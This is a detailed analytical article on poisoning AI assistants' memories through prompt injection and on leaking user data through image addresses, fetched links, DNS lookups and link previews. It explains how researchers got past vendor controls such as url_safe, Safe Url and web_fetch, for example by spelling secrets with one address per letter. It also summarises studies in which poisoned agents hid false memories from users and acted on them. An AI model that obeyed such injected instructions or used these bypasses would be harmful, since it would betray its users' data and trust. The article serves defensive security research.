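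The other reply is that much of memory's value comes from the assistant saving things without being asked. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways an agent writes to memory. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, save whatever seems to fit a standing policy, condense a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An approval prompt suits the first way best. If it appeared for the others too, users would have to do the work that memory was supposed to save them. Anthropic's study of coding agents also found that people approve requests too readily.

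The same paper compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model. Attackers got their entry saved in 34% of attempts against OpenClaw and 67% against Hermes, which saves more freely. The paper concludes that the features that make memory useful also make it easier to poison. It didn't measure how much more useful Hermes's memory was, so a vendor can't use it to judge whether the extra risk is worthwhile.

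### Keeping memory and untrusted content apart

A middle view is that memory and untrusted content shouldn't be active at the same time, which avoids most of the judgement. A strict block on tool use after browsing would have been one version of this. Rehberger tested ChatGPT for such a block and didn't find one.

Das and colleagues call their version "no-untrusted-write". When the assistant uses a tool that can read outside text, such as an inbox, the software sets a flag that blocks new memory writes for the rest of the session. The block applies whether or not the text looks hostile, and even if the user seems to have agreed to the write. If the software also set the flag for uploaded documents, it would stop the attack on Gemini, because the user's "yes" wouldn't clear the flag.

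They also tested a rule that allows the write but labels the entry as tainted. If the assistant recalls a tainted entry in a later session, that session becomes tainted too, and the software blocks every tool that can send data out. Their proof is that a planted entry can affect the assistant only if the assistant recalls it, recalling it taints the session, and a tainted session can't send anything. The rule blocks data when the assistant tries to send it, but it depends on a label that the software attached when the entry was saved. It would have stopped the September leak if the vendor had counted the new connector as a sending tool. It wouldn't have stopped the bad travel advice, because the assistant can still read a tainted entry and use it in an answer.

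Full separation would also keep saved memories out of the context while the assistant reads a stranger's page, so the page could neither add a memory nor steal one. But the assistant then couldn't use saved memories about the user to interpret the page. And if the user asked it to read an email and remember the sender's new phone number, it couldn't save the number.

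## Do outbound controls stop the leak?

Vendors have introduced one outbound control after another since 2023, and researchers have got data past nearly all of them, but most of the later leaks were much slower. SpAIware could send a whole message in one request, whereas some recent attacks need a separate request for every letter. That is too slow to steal a long document but fast enough to steal a name or a PIN.

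### Lists of trusted sites

In 2023, Microsoft repaired Bing Chat with a content security policy, a set of rules sent with a web page that limits which sites the browser may load images from. An injection could still make Bing Chat write an image address on an attacker's server, but the browser wouldn't send the request. Microsoft told Rehberger that June that a fix was in place, and he confirmed in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that his earlier attacks had stopped working. The policy still allowed four of Microsoft's Bing addresses, which Bing Chat needed for purposes such as showing pictures it had generated.

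Anyone can inspect a policy like this in their browser, but its protection depends on what the permitted servers do. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* points out that a permitted server may fetch an image for the browser, and that request can still reach an attacker. It describes SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw, as an attack of this kind.

OpenAI's url_safe check of December 2023 was harder to inspect, because it approved or rejected each image address without giving a reason. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He wrote on Embrace The Red that he could see no reason why the image for "a" loaded and the one for "d" didn't. He used the addresses that passed to send "hi" to his server, one letter per request.

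The security company Imperva later worked out much of the rule and described it in *From ChatBot To SpyBot*. An address passed if it already appeared, character for character, in what the user had supplied, including the user's custom instructions (standing preferences that ChatGPT applies to every chat). This made sense because an address that was there beforehand can't contain a secret the model has just added to it. But an attacker who could alter the custom instructions could put a separate address there for each letter. The check also accepted any fragment of the text, so one long address could serve for the whole alphabet if the model cut it off at a different point for each letter. Bare domain names always passed, so an attacker could also buy a domain for each letter at $1 to $2 apiece. Imperva still thought OpenAI had made it much harder to steal a lot of data unnoticed.

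The url_safe check also approved every address on some sites. Tenable told OpenAI in December 2024 that bing.com was one of them, and Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains the consequence. Bing's search results link to addresses on bing.com that forward the browser to other websites. Tenable got its own pages into Bing's index and used their forwarding links as image addresses. The check approved the links because they were on bing.com, and the browser ended up at Tenable's site. Each forwarding link leads to one fixed page, so an attacker would presumably need a different link for every letter. Tenable asked OpenAI for updates until March 2025, and OpenAI had not fixed the problem when the advisory was published.

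Rehberger found a trusted site that could leak data without forwarding. Microsoft rents storage on windows.net to anyone who opens an account, and account holders can read the log of requests to their storage. He showed on Embrace The Red that prompt injection could make ChatGPT put the user's recent conversations directly into a windows.net address, without spelling them out. The domain apache.org had the same weakness. He reported these gaps in October 2024, and they were still open when he published the attack in 2025. OpenAI blocked them around August of that year.

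A list of trusted sites therefore protects the user only if attackers can't collect data on any of them. That is hard to guarantee because reputable sites often let strangers receive information. The attack on Superhuman delivered the stolen emails to a Google Form. In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb lists a similar leak from Claude Code in June 2026 through Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Anthropic removed Hugging Face from the tool's list of approved domains.

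### Rules about exact addresses

OpenAI's next control applied to the whole address instead of the site. ChatGPT could open a link exactly as given but was not allowed to alter it, and would not add anything to it even when explicitly told to.

Radware bypassed this with ZombieAgent, which never altered an address. The attacker's email contained a ready-made list of 37 addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT opened them one at a time in the order that spelled the secret. Radware's example was the name "Zvika Doe", which took nine fetches. The requests went from OpenAI's servers before the user saw any reply. Because requests can arrive out of order, Radware also prepared addresses that stood for a character in a particular position, such as an "a" in fifth place.

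Another rule stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's address stored in memory. The entry Radware planted contained no address but directed ChatGPT to an email that contained one.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and confirmed three days later that an improved version worked every time. OpenAI released its fix on 16 December, as SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also reports. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the new rule was that ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat.

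In January 2026 OpenAI published the general form of this control, which it calls Safe Url. It works in three steps:

1. A crawler explores the public web, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, software looks for exactly the same address in the crawler's records.
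3. If the software finds a match, the address loads. Otherwise the software either tells the model to try another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

OpenAI prefers this to a list of well-known sites because many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, as bing.com did for Tenable. It also says a strict list would produce frequent warnings, which people would learn to click through.

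Besides images, OpenAI applies the control to page visits and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that compiles long reports from many sources. Canvas and ChatGPT's apps can run small programs. OpenAI runs these in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent.

OpenAI's stated guarantee is only that the check should prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". The agent's choice of one public address over another can still reveal something. According to Rehberger on Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this and highlights a remaining bypass he described in 2023, which uses one address per letter. The attacker's pages now have to be in OpenAI's index, but anyone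 with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT should refuse to visit the same address twice in a session, or use a stored copy the second time. Either would make it harder to spell out a word with repeated letters. But Radware's numbered addresses wouldn't repeat, because an "a" in second place has a different address from an "a" in fifth place. For a nine-character name, the attacker would need a small website with 37 × 9 = 333 indexed pages.

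Anthropic built a similar rule into web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can't open an address it has composed itself, only one that has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message, in search results or on a page it fetched earlier. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison (2025) noted that this rule was looser than the one he had hoped for, which would have allowed only addresses from the user. Anthropic warned developers of a "residual risk" and advised those worried about leaks to turn the tool off, restrict it to known domains or cap the number of fetches, since there was no cap by default.

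Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links on fetched pages. He built a website for an imaginary coffee shop that displayed the attack only to Claude, so a person who checked the site would have seen nothing odd. In the hidden version, he claimed that AI assistants had to identify themselves by finding their user's profile, and that Claude had to navigate there letter by letter. The page had a link for each letter, and each link led to a page with another set of letter links. Every address Claude opened had come from a page it had already fetched, so the tool allowed it. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had been impressed by the tool's design and called this a hole in it.

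One of the stolen facts was Paul's home city, which he had never told Claude. Claude had inferred it from the name of a hackathon at his high school, dyb reports. A fact may therefore be stolen even if someone carefully avoids mentioning it.

Since Anthropic withdrew that permission in July 2026, an attacker would have to get a page for each letter into Claude's search results, which is considerably harder than putting 27 links on one page. The fix also inconveniences ordinary users, because Claude can't click through the chapters of an online manual unless it gets each address another way.

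### How much data still fits

The amount of information in a leak can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the attacker can choose any text for an address, each character can be one of about 64 symbols, which is 6 bits. A single address of 2,000 characters then carries up to

$$2000 \times 6 = 12{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

This is about a page of text. If the model can only choose from a list of $N$ fixed addresses, the attacker learns only which one it chose. After $k$ fetches the attacker has at most

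$$k \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

ZombieAgent's list had 37 addresses, so each fetch carried about 5.2 bits, and the nine fetches for "Zvika Doe" carried about 47 bits. It would take about 2,300 of these fetches to carry as much as one free-form address can. Paul's pages each had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each fetch carried 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the whole theft took about 30 fetches and carried 143 bits.

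The table shows what this means for different secrets. The bits are upper limits, since real names and sentences are partly predictable.

| Secret | Bits, at most | Fetches, one character at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user is pregnant | 1 | 1 |
| A four-digit PIN | 13 | 4 |
| A six-digit login code | 20 | 6 |
| A nine-character name | 47 | 9 |
| A 16-digit card number | 53 | 16 |
| The name, employer and city in Paul's attack | 143 | about 30 |
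| An email of 2,000 characters | 10,400 | 2,000 |

Exact-address rules make it impractical to steal the email, let alone a user's whole chat history. The other secrets in the table are still small enough to leak, and an assistant's memory is likely to contain such secrets, or a user might mention them in passing. As dyb points out, the value per bit is high despite the low bandwidth.

An attacker can send more data per fetch by preparing more addresses, but the number needed grows quickly. Sending two characters per fetch instead of one takes 37² = 1,369 addresses instead of 37. Rehberger thinks a list of thousands is feasible. Addresses could also stand for whole facts instead of characters. If each of a thousand addresses stood for a different medical diagnosis, one fetch would reveal the user's.

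A planted memory also changes the sum, because the leak can continue from one conversation to the next. If the memory caused one unremarkable fetch in each of ten conversations a day, it could leak 52 bits a day, slightly more than the nine-character name. The model would have to keep track of what it had already sent, and the attacker would have to get around rules such as ChatGPT's refusal to open addresses from memory. No researcher mentioned here has demonstrated such a slow leak. But a fetch limit that resets with each conversation gives weaker protection against an instruction that persists across all of them.

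Loading an image from a fixed address can still reveal information about the user. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Permiso Security had found that ChatGPT automatically loaded images from web pages it had just summarised. The image address contained nothing from the chat, but the request gave the attacker the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and details of their browser. The same method could place false security alerts and malicious links inside ChatGPT's reply.

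These figures assume that the control blocks free-form addresses. If the user approves a link despite Safe Url's warning, the browser sends the full address, and the attacker can again extract 12,000 bits in one request.

### Looking for leaks in the traffic

If a control can't close the channel completely, software might still detect a leak in progress. Lan and colleagues, who found that an allowlist blocked every attempt but warnings to the model didn't, also tested how easily an attacker can disguise a leak. They hid instructions to send the secret, either whole or in four pieces, in a web page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

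The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the model's visible reply looked harmless, so a filter on replies would have missed them. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Averaged over the combinations, a request got through in 77% of runs with a split secret and 99% of runs with a whole one. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26% of runs when the secret was split, compared with 97% when it was whole. Each piece was four characters long and could pass for routine technical data.

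Lan and colleagues also tried filters that inspect outgoing addresses. One blocked words such as "password" and "token". Another measured how random a value looked, because access keys look more random than ordinary words. No secret got out with either filter in place, but the evidence for the filters is limited. The randomness filter had nothing to block, because the model never tried to send the secret in those runs, although it had tried in every run without a defence. The researchers also tested the filters only with whole secrets. The randomness filter ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it wouldn't have examined a four-character piece.

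A third filter blocked suspicious domain endings and paths containing words like "collect" or "steal". It stopped every attempt, but an attacker who knew about it could choose a different name. The strict list of permitted domains is the most convincing defence that Lan and colleagues tested, although they warn that attackers could get past it by using redirects on trusted sites or compromised legitimate sites.

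To catch split secrets, they recommend examining requests together and limiting the number per session. dyb suggests a more specific alarm for repeated fetches from one site where each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's attack before the whole name leaked, but it would have missed ZombieAgent, whose addresses were all the same length. dyb also accepts that the alarm might go off when someone reads an ordinary series of pages.

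*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied models secretly trained to leak data, a different threat from injection that uses the same channels. In its tests, filtering the text that the models retrieved didn't prevent the leaks, because the stolen data travelled inside requests that looked relevant to the task. The paper proposes limits on how much each tool can send and how random the contents may be. With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, a limit of five fetches would cap the leak at 26 bits, which is enough for a PIN but not for most names.

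The paper also proposes barring agents from both reading private memory and making arbitrary outbound requests in the same run unless they have special permission. This would work against slow leaks too, because a model can't leak a secret it doesn't have. The drawback is similar to that of keeping memory and untrusted content apart.

### Requests that bypass the check

An address check protects the user only from requests that go through it. When an agent sends a link in Telegram or Slack, the messaging app fetches the preview (known as link unfurling), so a check on the agent's own browsing tool doesn't apply. The remedy is to turn previews off. For OpenClaw in Telegram, this takes one line in a settings file, and PromptArmor found that its test server received no data after the change.

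PromptArmor thinks the messaging company has to offer the preview setting and the agent's developer has to use it. It would like messaging apps to let people set previews separately for each chat, so they could keep previews in conversations with other people.

Data can also leak through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, even if no web page loads. A computer looks up a website's name there before contacting the site. The name can contain data, which reaches whoever runs the directory for that domain. The software company CloudEagle describes an attack that used these lookups to send data out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The attack could start with a prompt the user had copied from a forum, or with a customised version of ChatGPT that posed as a doctor and analysed the user's medical files. OpenAI closed this channel on 20 February 2026.

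Anthropic has faced a similar variety of leaks. dyb lists six from Claude's products between October 2025 and July 2026, each through a different channel. In the first, which Rehberger found, the injection made Claude upload files to Anthropic's own servers using the attacker's access key, so the files ended up in the attacker's account even though the destination was trusted. Anthropic fixed all six, usually by restricting the feature involved.

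dyb argues that vendors can't keep up this way, because they close channels one at a time while each new tool can combine with all the existing ones to create several more. Six cases aren't enough to establish that. They include only successful attacks, and some of the new tools may have added no usable channel. But the cases do make it risky to assume, after any one repair, that the data has no other way out.

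### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest control turns channels off instead of checking each request. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began offering to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives its effects as of early December 2026:

- ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be missing or out of date.
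- It may not display images in ordinary replies or retrieve images from the web, though users can still upload and generate them.
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, are unavailable.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas connect to the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can work on files the user uploads.

On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to connected services, and changes to data in them, where these conflict with its protections.

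Reading pages from stored copies stops the leak that exact-address rules leave open, where ChatGPT's choice of addresses reveals data. Safe Url only slows this leak. If ChatGPT opens 37 different pages in an order that spells a name, it reads all of them from OpenAI's own copies. OpenAI says no live browsing requests leave its network, so the attacker's server has nothing to log.

But users give up a lot with this setting, and OpenAI says most of them don't need it. It also has exceptions. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app post or change anything where an attacker might see the result, since a comment on a shared document can leak data just as a web address can.

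OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the flaw it patched in Lockdown Mode was the only one. It says data could still escape through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques.

OpenAI also states that Lockdown Mode "does not change memory". Users can still upload files, and an injection in a file could save a false memory entry. The entry would remain if the user turned Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which takes a few clicks, and could then make ChatGPT try to send data out through the reopened channels. Even if the user never turned Lockdown Mode off, the entry could change what ChatGPT told them.

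## What harm does a poisoned memory do when no data can leave?

Even if a vendor closes every outbound channel, a poisoned memory can still shape the answers that the user reads and may act on. Closing every channel means that the assistant and its app can't load an outside address, send a message or post anything where an attacker might read it. This is stricter than Lockdown Mode, which still lets some apps connect.

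### Five planted entries

The table assumes this perfect block and considers five entries that an attacker might plant. A harm is "demonstrated" if researchers have produced it in a working system, "attempted" if someone has tried it on the public, and "hypothetical" if it is only a scenario.

| Planted entry | Does the block stop the harm? | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send my chats to this server | Yes | An unwanted entry that could work again if a channel reopened | Demonstrated, before vendors' repairs |
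| Treat company X as a trusted source | No | Biased recommendations | Attempted by 31 companies; biased answers demonstrated in tests |
| A false medical fact | No | Advice that is wrong for this user | Demonstrated, without figures |
| Refuse to answer | No | An assistant that is useless until the user removes the entry | Demonstrated |
| A false payment or support contact | Only if the assistant itself pays or sends the message | A user who pays or phones the attacker | Misdirected emails demonstrated; misdirected users hypothetical |

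An instruction to send chats to a server achieves nothing if the server never receives them. Radware's ZombieAgent attack also planted a rule telling ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user shared. If no data could leave, this rule would only store secrets in the user's own ChatGPT memory, but an attacker could steal more if a channel reopened.

A biased recommendation, a false medical history or a refusal can do harm even when no data leaves the assistant. The harm occurs during the conversation or through what the user does afterwards.

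The harm from a false contact depends on who acts on it. If an agent sends a payment or an email itself, it uses an outbound channel, so the block can stop it. But a chat assistant might give the user the attacker's phone number to call about a problem with their bank account. The user may then read out their account details to the attacker during a call that no control on the assistant covers.

### Companies that plant recommendations

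In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were already trying to influence AI assistants' memories to promote themselves. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the reader expects, followed by an instruction to remember the site as, for example, a trusted source for citations. One financial blog asked assistants to treat it as the go-to source on cryptocurrency and finance in future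 conversations. A health service asked to be remembered as a source of expertise, and the most aggressive companies inserted whole sales pitches for their products.

Every case involved a real business, one of which sold security products. Such companies don't need much skill, because free tools automate the process. Microsoft traced the trend to tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names another, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

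In SpAIware, the assistant read the hostile text on a page. Here the text arrives in the user's message box, although the user didn't write it, so a system that records where instructions come from might attribute it to the user. But the user might notice it, since the full prompt is visible in the link and in the message box.

The study is strong evidence of attempted harm. Microsoft used a fictional productivity website to show that an attempt can succeed. After a user clicked the site's button, the assistant's list of memories included an entry, dated 29 January 2026, naming the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Microsoft gives no figures on how many people clicked the real buttons, how often an assistant saved the entry or how much later answers changed. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported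 in Copilot no longer occurred.

Microsoft's accounts of serious damage are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog, asks an assistant weeks later to compare cloud providers, and commits millions to the provider the blog promoted. In another, a parent asks whether an online game is safe for an eight-year-old. The assistant treats the game's publisher as a trusted source and doesn't mention the game's unmoderated chat.

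Two larger searches have looked for hostile prompts on web pages instead of in emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,300 injections, mostly in a collection of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025. Roughly 1,500 of them tried to manipulate reputations. Such counts can exaggerate how many people are involved. For example, one prompt, which told AI systems to treat its page as the authoritative source on a topic and trust no other, appeared 541 times on a single site.

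Khodayari and colleagues also measured whether such prompts work. In 5,200 trials, they gave 13 models pages containing injections and asked for summaries. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, at most 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. But many of the prompts were crude and opened with some version of "ignore all previous instructions". A polite request to remember a useful website, sent from the user's own message box, is much harder for a model to recognise as an attack.

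Google searched several monthly snapshots of the public web and also found businesses promoting themselves with hidden prompts. An automated marketing tool seemed to have written some of these prompts. Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That category covered data theft and destructive commands, so the increase doesn't show that promotion was growing. Google found few attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment.

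These searches give some reason to doubt that data theft is the main danger. OpenAI said theft was the most common aim of the attacks it saw people develop against ChatGPT, but the prompts Microsoft found in emails were for advertising. One likely reason is that a company can promote itself under its own name, while a thief risks prosecution. The searches would also miss many thieves, because someone who wants a particular person's data is more likely to email that person than to leave a prompt on a public page.

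Guarding an assistant's memory would not stop attackers from biasing its advice through what it finds online. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research suggesting that text on Reddit can sway AI search tools, which often return whatever most resembles the user's question. But a Reddit post affects an answer only if the assistant finds it, while a preference planted in memory can affect answers even when the assistant doesn't search.

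### How often a planted memory changes the answer

Pulipaka and colleagues ran laboratory tests that measured what Microsoft didn't. They planted false memories through documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then opened a new conversation of three to six turns without the document. Another model judged whether the assistant's replies reflected the false memory. For tasks in which the model acts through tools, they used a simulated OpenClaw environment. The table gives the results for six models, each of which chose what to save. The figures for changed behaviour cover requests related to the false memory and are conditional on the system having recalled it.

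| Model | Saved, conversation goals | Changed the conversation | Saved, agent goals | Changed the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 54% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 69% | 7% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 83% | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 85% | 89% | 80% |

Models that resisted saving false memories didn't necessarily resist using them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the agent memories, but it acted on 60% of those the researchers gave it. GPT-5.4 saved almost everything but used the false memory in fewer than half of the conversations.

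The full attack, from saving the poisoned memory to changing the assistant's behaviour, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. It almost always failed on unrelated subjects.

Commercial manipulation and operational sabotage were among the easiest goals to plant, and data exfiltration was among the harder ones. An attacker who can no longer steal data may therefore find the remaining attacks easier. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the live websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the results show that real products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

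Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They put one hostile email among ordinary ones in an agent's inbox. The attack counted as a success only if the email made the agent save a false memory, kept it from mentioning this to the user and changed its behaviour in a later session. The false memories concerned health and safety, financial loss, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity and disruption of the user's work. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases with OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

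These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They started with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the harmful behaviour. The other 92 would presumably have failed however well the email was written. If the 56 test cases were typical of the 108, the success rate across all the original candidates would be roughly

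$$0.875 \times \frac{108}{200} \approx 47\%$$

This is still a serious result for a single email, but it suggests that many false memories have no effect, even when they are in the right place.

A planted entry also has to compete with everything else in memory. *MemoryDojo* placed one hostile text in an agent's first task and followed the agent through a series of later ones. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five different memory systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of the later tasks. An automated search for better wording raised the range to 9% to 46%. The range fell to between 0% and 5% in longer series that mixed several kinds of work, with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory.

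*MemPoison* found that a larger memory gave less protection. It tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B with two memory systems, and the rate of corrupted behaviour fell by 11 to 25 percentage points as the memory grew from 50 records to 500. With 500 records, the rate was still 39% to 44%. *MemPoison* built its histories around particular target cases, whereas *MemoryDojo* counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the attack. A large memory probably makes a planted entry appear less often, but not much less harmful when it does appear.

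An attack that succeeds in few tasks can still do harm. With Memora, one of the memory systems in MemoryDojo, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 5% of tasks after the 50 conversations, but it did so at least once in 45% of the runs. One wrong payment is enough to harm the user, whereas a biased recommendation may need to appear many times before the user buys anything.

### False facts about health

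Radware reported that it had also manipulated the medical history that ChatGPT stored about a user, which led ChatGPT to give harmful and misleading medical advice. This harm didn't require any data to leave the conversation. Radware describes the demonstration in one sentence and doesn't say what the false history was, what advice followed or how many attempts it took. The demonstration shows that the harm is possible in a real product, but not how likely or severe it would be.

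A hostile file could make ChatGPT modify and delete memories as well as create them. Rehberger showed in 2024 that hostile text could delete all of a user's memories. Suppose a user has told an assistant about a penicillin allergy, and an attacker gets the assistant to delete that entry. The remaining entries are all true, so if the user checks the list for false ones, they will find none.

Health memories can mislead an assistant even without an attacker. In one scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how memories make agents less safe, a user describes "same old" bouts of breathlessness a few times a year, and the assistant suggests monitoring an episode at home for 24 hours if it matches the usual pattern. In others, the assistant treats an old medication change as a general rule, or forgets that a pregnancy has changed what is safe. An attacker who planted a false "usual pattern"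 could presumably make the assistant give the same reassurance to someone with a new and dangerous symptom.

False medical facts are hard for a user to catch because the resulting advice can be sensible for someone else. The user might become suspicious if the assistant oddly favored one brand, but wouldn't if it suggested a normal dose of a common drug, even if that dose was wrong for them.

### Refusals and disruption

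In July 2024 Rehberger demonstrated on Embrace The Red that a web page could plant a memory that made ChatGPT refuse to help in later chats as well. Security specialists call this a denial of service. Blocking outbound data doesn't prevent it, because a refusal sends no data.

The harm is usually limited, because the user notices at once and can delete the entry or turn memory off. It would be worse for someone who needed the assistant for urgent work and didn't know memory was the cause. An entry that makes the assistant slightly worse at its job could last much longer. Zhang and colleagues included such disruption among their five types of harm, but their overall success rates don't measure how well it worked by itself.

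People do try to disrupt AI systems outside research, though mostly without using memory. Khodayari and colleagues found a prompt on 1,018 sites that told any visiting AI to repeat a fixed text indefinitely. Google found a page designed to lure AI agents to another page that never finished loading. Many of those responsible seem to be website owners trying to keep AI crawlers away, and they have little reason to interfere with one user's assistant for months. Google also found commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but thought they were unlikely to work.

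### False contacts

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests attacks on office assistants that handle email and calendars. In the main example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

The researchers tested five memory systems and four models in 16 scenarios, which also included other attacks. The agents saved the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it later affected their behaviour at an average rate of about 60%. The models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the rates may be lower for the strongest models.

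Blocking messages to unknown addresses would stop the misdirected email, but only if the software keeps its list of known addresses outside the memory the attacker altered. Otherwise, the false address will count as known. MemoryDojo gives a similar example, in which an email presents forwarding outgoing invoices as the user's own preference. Without memory, the agent might forward one invoice, but with memory it could forward every later one. The misdirected email and the forwarded invoices are both data leaks, and a perfect outbound control would stop them.

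The control doesn't help if the user asks the assistant for the address and then writes the email themselves. It also doesn't help if the user asks for a supplier's bank details or a helpline number. These cases are hypothetical, but they only require the assistant to use memory as intended, by repeating a saved fact when the user asks for it.

### Do people act on bad advice?

These tests measure only the assistant's behaviour. In a chat, the user still has to act on the answer. The best evidence on how much a secretly biased chatbot influences people is about politics.

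For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, for some participants, they gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

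The hidden instructions were in the system prompt, where Rehberger also found ChatGPT's saved memories, so the experiment is a fair comparison for a planted memory. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21% of votes and the covert argument about 1%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

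One cause of the small effect was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people was therefore about

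$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067 \text{ standard deviations}$$

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Rarity accounts for a factor of about two, so the remaining factor of about five must have other causes. One is probably that a passing remark has less effect. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income when it came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

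Neither cause applies in the same way when someone asks for advice. A person who asks which payroll service to buy, or whether two medicines are safe together, has raised the subject, and the whole answer is about it. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that software is far more likely to recall a planted memory when the request is related to it.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

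The participants also already had a view on basic income, which the chatbot had to argue against. Velez and colleagues chose the subject partly because such views tend to be weak, but a buyer comparing two unfamiliar payroll services may have no view at all. A false fact, such as a wrong phone number, can also mislead a user without presenting any argument to resist.

A small effect also matters more for money and health than for opinion. An average shift of 1% in a poll matters only in a close vote, but if 1% of the people who asked an assistant for their bank's number phoned a fraudster instead, each of them could lose their savings.

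The effects may also be smaller, because shoppers compare prices and read reviews, and patients can ask a doctor or pharmacist. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Those whose earlier chats had offered many openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but were no more persuaded by it. Planting the same recommendation more widely in a user's conversations might therefore achieve little.

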